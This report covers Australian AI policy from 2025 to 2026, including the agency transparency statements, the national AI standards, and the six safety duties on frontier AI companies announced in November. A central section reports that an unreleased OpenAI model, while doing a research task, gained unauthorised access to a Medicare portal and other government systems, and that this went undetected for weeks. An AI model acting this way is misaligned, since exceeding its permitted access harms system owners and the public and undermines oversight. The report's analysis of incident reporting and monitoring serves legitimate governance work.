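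Greg Sadler, who speaks for Good Ancestors and the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, said a world-leading institute would help Australia understand advanced AI and prevent serious risks. Good Ancestors had asked for both an institute and an AI Act, but got only the institute.

### Unions, business and opposition parties

The ACTU had opposed any delay to the guardrails, yet it welcomed the Plan that dropped them. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, said the Plan had workers' rights at its heart (Bawden, 2025, *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*). The unions had reason to be pleased, because the government now expected employers to consult workers about AI and wanted unions to help guide its adoption. This was closer to the ACTU's main demand than the guardrails had been, though much weaker than the enforceable agreements it had asked for. Mitchell also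 expected the AISI to ensure that AI products complied with Australian law before they went on the market, but the government had given it no power to hold a product back.

Business groups supported the plan's reliance on existing laws but worried about union influence. Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council, said existing laws already provided "world-leading safeguards" and wanted a full gap analysis before anyone proposed extending workplace protections. The Minerals Council, which represents mining companies, called for light regulation and had warned in July against giving unions a veto over new technology.

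The Greens and the Coalition both attacked the government. David Shoebridge of the Greens, who had helped lead the Senate inquiry, dismissed the government's faith in existing laws as "glib assurances". Alex Hawke, the Coalition's industry spokesman, said that the AISI did not make up for Labor's "dithering" and that AI must not become a "trojan horse" for unions. In *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI*, he called the end of the advisory body "a kick in the teeth" for business, which would have used it to talk to the government about regulation.

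Ayres told critics that the government would keep refining the Plan as the technology changed. His answer allowed for new rules later but did not specify what would trigger them.

### The reply to the Senate committee

The government still had to respond formally to the Senate committee's call for an AI Act. In its response, dated March 2026, it grouped the committee's recommendations into seven themes without saying which ones it accepted. It addressed the AI Act and six other recommendations from the final report in a section on safety and regulation, where it repeated that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. This implies that it rejected the proposed Act. Elsewhere in the response, the government explicitly said that it had accepted two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt.

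Those two recommendations led to one of the firmer commitments in the reply, a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, with safeguards and transparency requirements. The government also promised to legislate the digital duty of care. It cited an analysis forecasting no major effects on employment for at least a decade. The analysis was based on the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier.

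### How agencies handled their own AI

The existing-laws approach depends on government agencies, dozens of which reportedly missed a deadline for a simpler task. A 2024 policy required most agencies to publish a statement about their own use of AI by 28 February 2025. InnovationAus' *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline* reported the following Monday that 55 had done so and that almost 40 per cent of the nearly 100 agencies covered were late. Wilson's ABC report, *Dozens of Australian government agencies miss AI transparency deadlines after soft regulation*, called missed disclosure deadlines a failure of "the first test" of letting agencies police themselves. The deadline fell nine months before the Plan, so the late statements are not evidence of the Plan's effects.

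For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) searched for agencies' AI transparency statements six months after the deadline, first through Google and then on each agency's website. They found 110, some of them voluntary. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, gave them a list of 92 bodies that it apparently considered fully compliant. The list included a health agency that had closed in 2014.

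The researchers also listed 30 bodies that might be subject to the policy but for which they could find no statement. The list probably overstates the problem. It includes the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency, corporate bodies that the policy only encouraged to take part, and Region (2026) reported that the DTA considered some of the 30 out of scope. Coalition senator James Paterson claimed in *Labor's secrecy culture extends to AI* (2025) that "most agencies are ignoring the policy", although more than half had met the original deadline.

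Many of the statements were uninformative. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the DTA's wording, so readers could not tell whether the public dealt with AI directly, was only slightly affected by it, or had a human checking the results. Fourteen did not mention human oversight, and half of these came from agencies that used AI. The policy carried no penalties, and Weatherall and her co-authors doubted that a court would enforce it.

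On 31 March 2026 the DTA (2026) published a central register of the statements, as the researchers had recommended. By July every relevant agency had complied, according to a DTA official cited in Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). So agencies published without the threat of a penalty, though many were late. But they only had to describe their own software on a web page, whereas under the Plan they also had to find out what other organisations' software was doing.

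## Mandatory duties announced for frontier AI companies in 2026

On 1 April 2026 the government still told the Senate committee that established laws were the foundation for dealing with AI. On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that it would legislate national AI standards, and he created an Office of AI in his department to draft them. The announcement contained little about the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI became the main subject in November, after the government learned that an OpenAI model had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

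### The July standards

The standards were mostly about data centres. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) promised to legally require large new centres to underwrite their own power supply, so that other customers would not pay for it. Operators would also have to cover their full share of connection costs, cut their power use when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. These rules would be stronger than the voluntary expectations the government had issued for data centres in March.

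The plans for copyright were less developed. Albanese said companies should not train AI on Australian works unless the artists controlled their use and price. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* reports that he described anything less as theft but gave no details of the arrangement. The arrangement would have little effect unless it covered companies that train their models overseas.

The release mentioned safety mainly as one of several requirements, along with energy and water, that the standards would make easier to verify. It contained no specific safety duty for companies that build models. According to the release, the standards were expected "to be legislated early next year", but Albanese said in the speech that he expected only to introduce the legislation by then.

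Albanese said it was natural that the government had so far responded to AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", but that it now wanted a coordinated national approach. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the Office of AI would design the standards and bring together AI work from across government. The industry department, which had written both the guardrails and the National AI Plan, would no longer lead alone.

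Kimberlee Weatherall, who had served on the expert group behind the guardrails, was not surprised by the change. She told Information Age that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot", but she wanted to know how the government would pay for local models and for the computing power that researchers need. Sue Keay, director of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, welcomed the announcements but found them "very light on detail" about public investment. Belinda Dennett, head of the industry body Data Centres Australia, said that whether the laws attracted or deterred investment would depend on the details. These comments, like most of the speech, were mainly about industrial policy.

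### The July safety priorities

The following week six ministers issued a joint release on safety. Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, listed five areas of work:

- a digital duty of care, requiring AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harms in advance
- a second round of privacy reform
- workplace safety, through a forum of government, employers and unions
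- consumer law, including prices set by surveillance of shoppers and AI agents that buy things for people
- automated decisions by federal agencies

The government committed to legislate only the duty of care, and it had already made that commitment in March. The ministers promised to consult on privacy and to "examine options" on consumer law. Like the 2024 guardrails, the duty of care would apply before anyone came to harm, but the ministers did not specify what steps a company would have to take.

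Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the "renewed energy around AI governance" but asked whether the plan was coherent. There is some reason to doubt that it was, because four ministers led the five priorities and the release did not mention the Office of AI, which Albanese had created a week earlier to coordinate such work.

The ministers reported that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had begun testing frontier models and had finished a project with Gradient Institute on the risks that arise when AI agents interact.

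### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that pays Medicare and welfare benefits. The model was doing an internet research task at the time, according to the *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C). The document describes the model's activity as "mis-aligned", meaning that its developer had not intended it.

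Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from OpenAI's account and news reports. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while checking old training and evaluation runs because of a separate incident in July. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, it emailed a public Services Australia inbox. Staff read the email the next day and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, on 15 September. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. By 24 September, Albanese had made the breach public and ordered a rapid review.

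For about eight weeks of those 84 days, OpenAI did not know what its model had done. It then took nearly four more weeks to tell the agency. A duty to report incidents could have shortened only the second delay, because shortening the first would have required better monitoring of the model. The government was also slow, taking 12 days after the email to send the company its first questions.

The direct consequences appear to have been small. The model reached three government systems besides the portal, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that it accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Albanese later called the privacy implications minor but said a similar incident elsewhere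 might be more serious.

Even OpenAI did not know about the breach when Albanese announced the national standards in July, so the incident cannot explain the decision to legislate. It probably explains why the government later added duties on security and incident reporting, though it was not the only pressure. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) described global unease after several hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

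### OpenAI before the parliamentary inquiry

Parliament had also begun an inquiry before the government knew of the breach. Both houses agreed on 20 August to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to a law firm's client briefing, *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The opposition claimed the idea as its own. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) said in *Joint Statement* that the committee would examine, among other subjects, whether existing laws were adequate.

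OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying it should have handled its response better and shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to the committee in early October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Kwon described new monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. This is one of the easier duties for a company to support because it does not restrict how models are built.

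Toby Walsh, the AI professor who had welcomed the AISI, wrote that it was "disappointing" that the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions. Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, the deputy chair, then demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied any himself, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026).

The committee sent its early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, where they would report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them, a condition that would not apply to models trained elsewhere.

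David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, complained that the prime minister's office had vetted the letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the news agency AAP saw a copy on which a senior adviser had suggested changes and marked some passages "fine". The Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Duniam insisted that the committee was independent. The annotations make the letter weaker evidence of what the committee would have advised on its own, though they do not prove that the adviser changed any recommendation.

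### The duties announced on 10 November

On 10 November Albanese announced that the national AI standards would include safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties. A company would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from its models
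3. notify the government rapidly of incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of its models
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that broke them. The AISI would carry out the independent evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The fourth duty would give the institute a legal basis for access to models, so it would not depend on negotiating with companies.

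Ministers left several important terms undefined. They described frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, so a company slightly behind the leaders cannot tell whether the rules apply to it. In 2024 the industry department had asked about a computing threshold, which would be more precise. Ministers also did not say what "rapidly" meant or how large a penalty might be.

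These gaps make it hard to apply the duties even to the incident that prompted them. OpenAI's nearly four weeks of silence would break most plausible reporting deadlines, but nobody has yet written the standard for judging whether it also failed to maintain adequate security controls. When reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

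Some headlines wrongly suggested that the duties were already law. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) appeared under a heading that Australia "legislates" six obligations, but correctly reported that the government expected legislation in early 2027. *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation.

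### What the rapid review recommended

The government released the rapid review's 18 recommendations on the same day and accepted all of them. But several asked it only to consider an idea, so by accepting them it committed itself to little. These are the main measures from both announcements:

| Measure | What the government committed to do |
|---|---|
| Six duties on frontier AI companies | Legislate them |
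| AI safety regulator | Create it and give it power to enforce penalties |
| Time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | Consider it |
| Protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses | Explore options |
| Criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation | Consider them |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | Consider it |

Ministers promised to make companies report incidents to the government. The reviewers asked ministers to consider a rule that would set a deadline for reporting and cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Depending on how the law defines an incident, a company might have to report a break-in but not a model that deceived its testers.

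The protections for disclosure address the risk that companies expecting punishment for every incident may avoid looking for them. OpenAI found this incident by checking its own records. The reviewers suggested modelling the protections on existing rules that limit how agencies can use information companies give them about cyber attacks.

The "failure to prevent" offence would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Many crimes require proof of what a person knew or intended, which is difficult when a model acts in a way that nobody at the company asked for. Under this offence, a court could look at the company's precautions instead. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said companies should not be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

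Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* described the idea as a world first. The effect would depend largely on what counted as reasonable steps. If courts judged companies against their own published safety frameworks, companies would have a reason to promise less in them.

The government did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". The public cannot check his claim against the evidence. Services Australia, which had taken 12 days to contact OpenAI, helped carry out the review.

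### How the duties compare with the 2024 guardrails

The November duties are much narrower than the ten guardrails, but they are more specific about the companies at the frontier.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models that operate in Australia |
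| Harms covered | Harm to rights, health, safety, legal position, groups and society | Serious risks from frontier models, and security incidents |
| Incident reports | From deployers to developers | From developers to the government |
| People affected by AI | A right to be told and an internal complaints process | Nothing announced |
| Enforcement | Undecided, with existing regulators or a new one as options | A new AI safety regulator |

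The new rules would place no duties on the employer, and none on the maker of the CV scanner unless it also built frontier models. If the scanner ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have to manage that model's "serious risks", but ministers have not said whether these include discrimination. The applicant would still depend on discrimination and privacy law, as she does under the National AI Plan.

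The new duties fit the Medicare incident better than the guardrails proposed in 2024. Those guardrails focused on assessing systems before use, and this model caused trouble before OpenAI had released it. They would have required a developer to test the model and disclose a large training run, but did not clearly require the developer to tell the government when something went wrong. The first and third new duties directly address this kind of case.

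The narrower scope also avoids many of the costs that worried the Productivity Commission. A few large companies would bear the remaining costs, and the duties would overlap less with existing regulation because no regulator currently oversees general-purpose models themselves. Ordinary businesses that use AI would continue to be regulated through existing laws.

### Reactions and the inquiry's final report

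Walsh argued that the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wanted criminal liability for the people who run them. The proposed offence might not achieve this, because the reviewers described it as an offence by the company. Several other AI experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted over the June breach, but the company will not face criminal penalties for it.

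The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set skill requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The question matters most for the AISI, because the government had set its small budget before announcing these evaluations.

The parliamentary committee published its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported an AI safety regulator and wanted a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Because the opposition had proposed the inquiry and one of its senators helped lead it, the committee's support is a sign that both major parties might back a regulator, though it does not commit the Coalition to vote for a bill it has not seen.

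The committee also recommended a way for creators to get paid when companies train models on their work, with penalties for companies that refuse. It asked the government to encourage earlier consultation with staff about AI at work, rather than the enforceable agreements that unions wanted. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported training frontier models in Australia, subject to conditions on the companies, and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

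Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the recommendations a solid start if the government acted on them. The government can accept or reject each one, and it still has to turn the six duties it announced into a bill.
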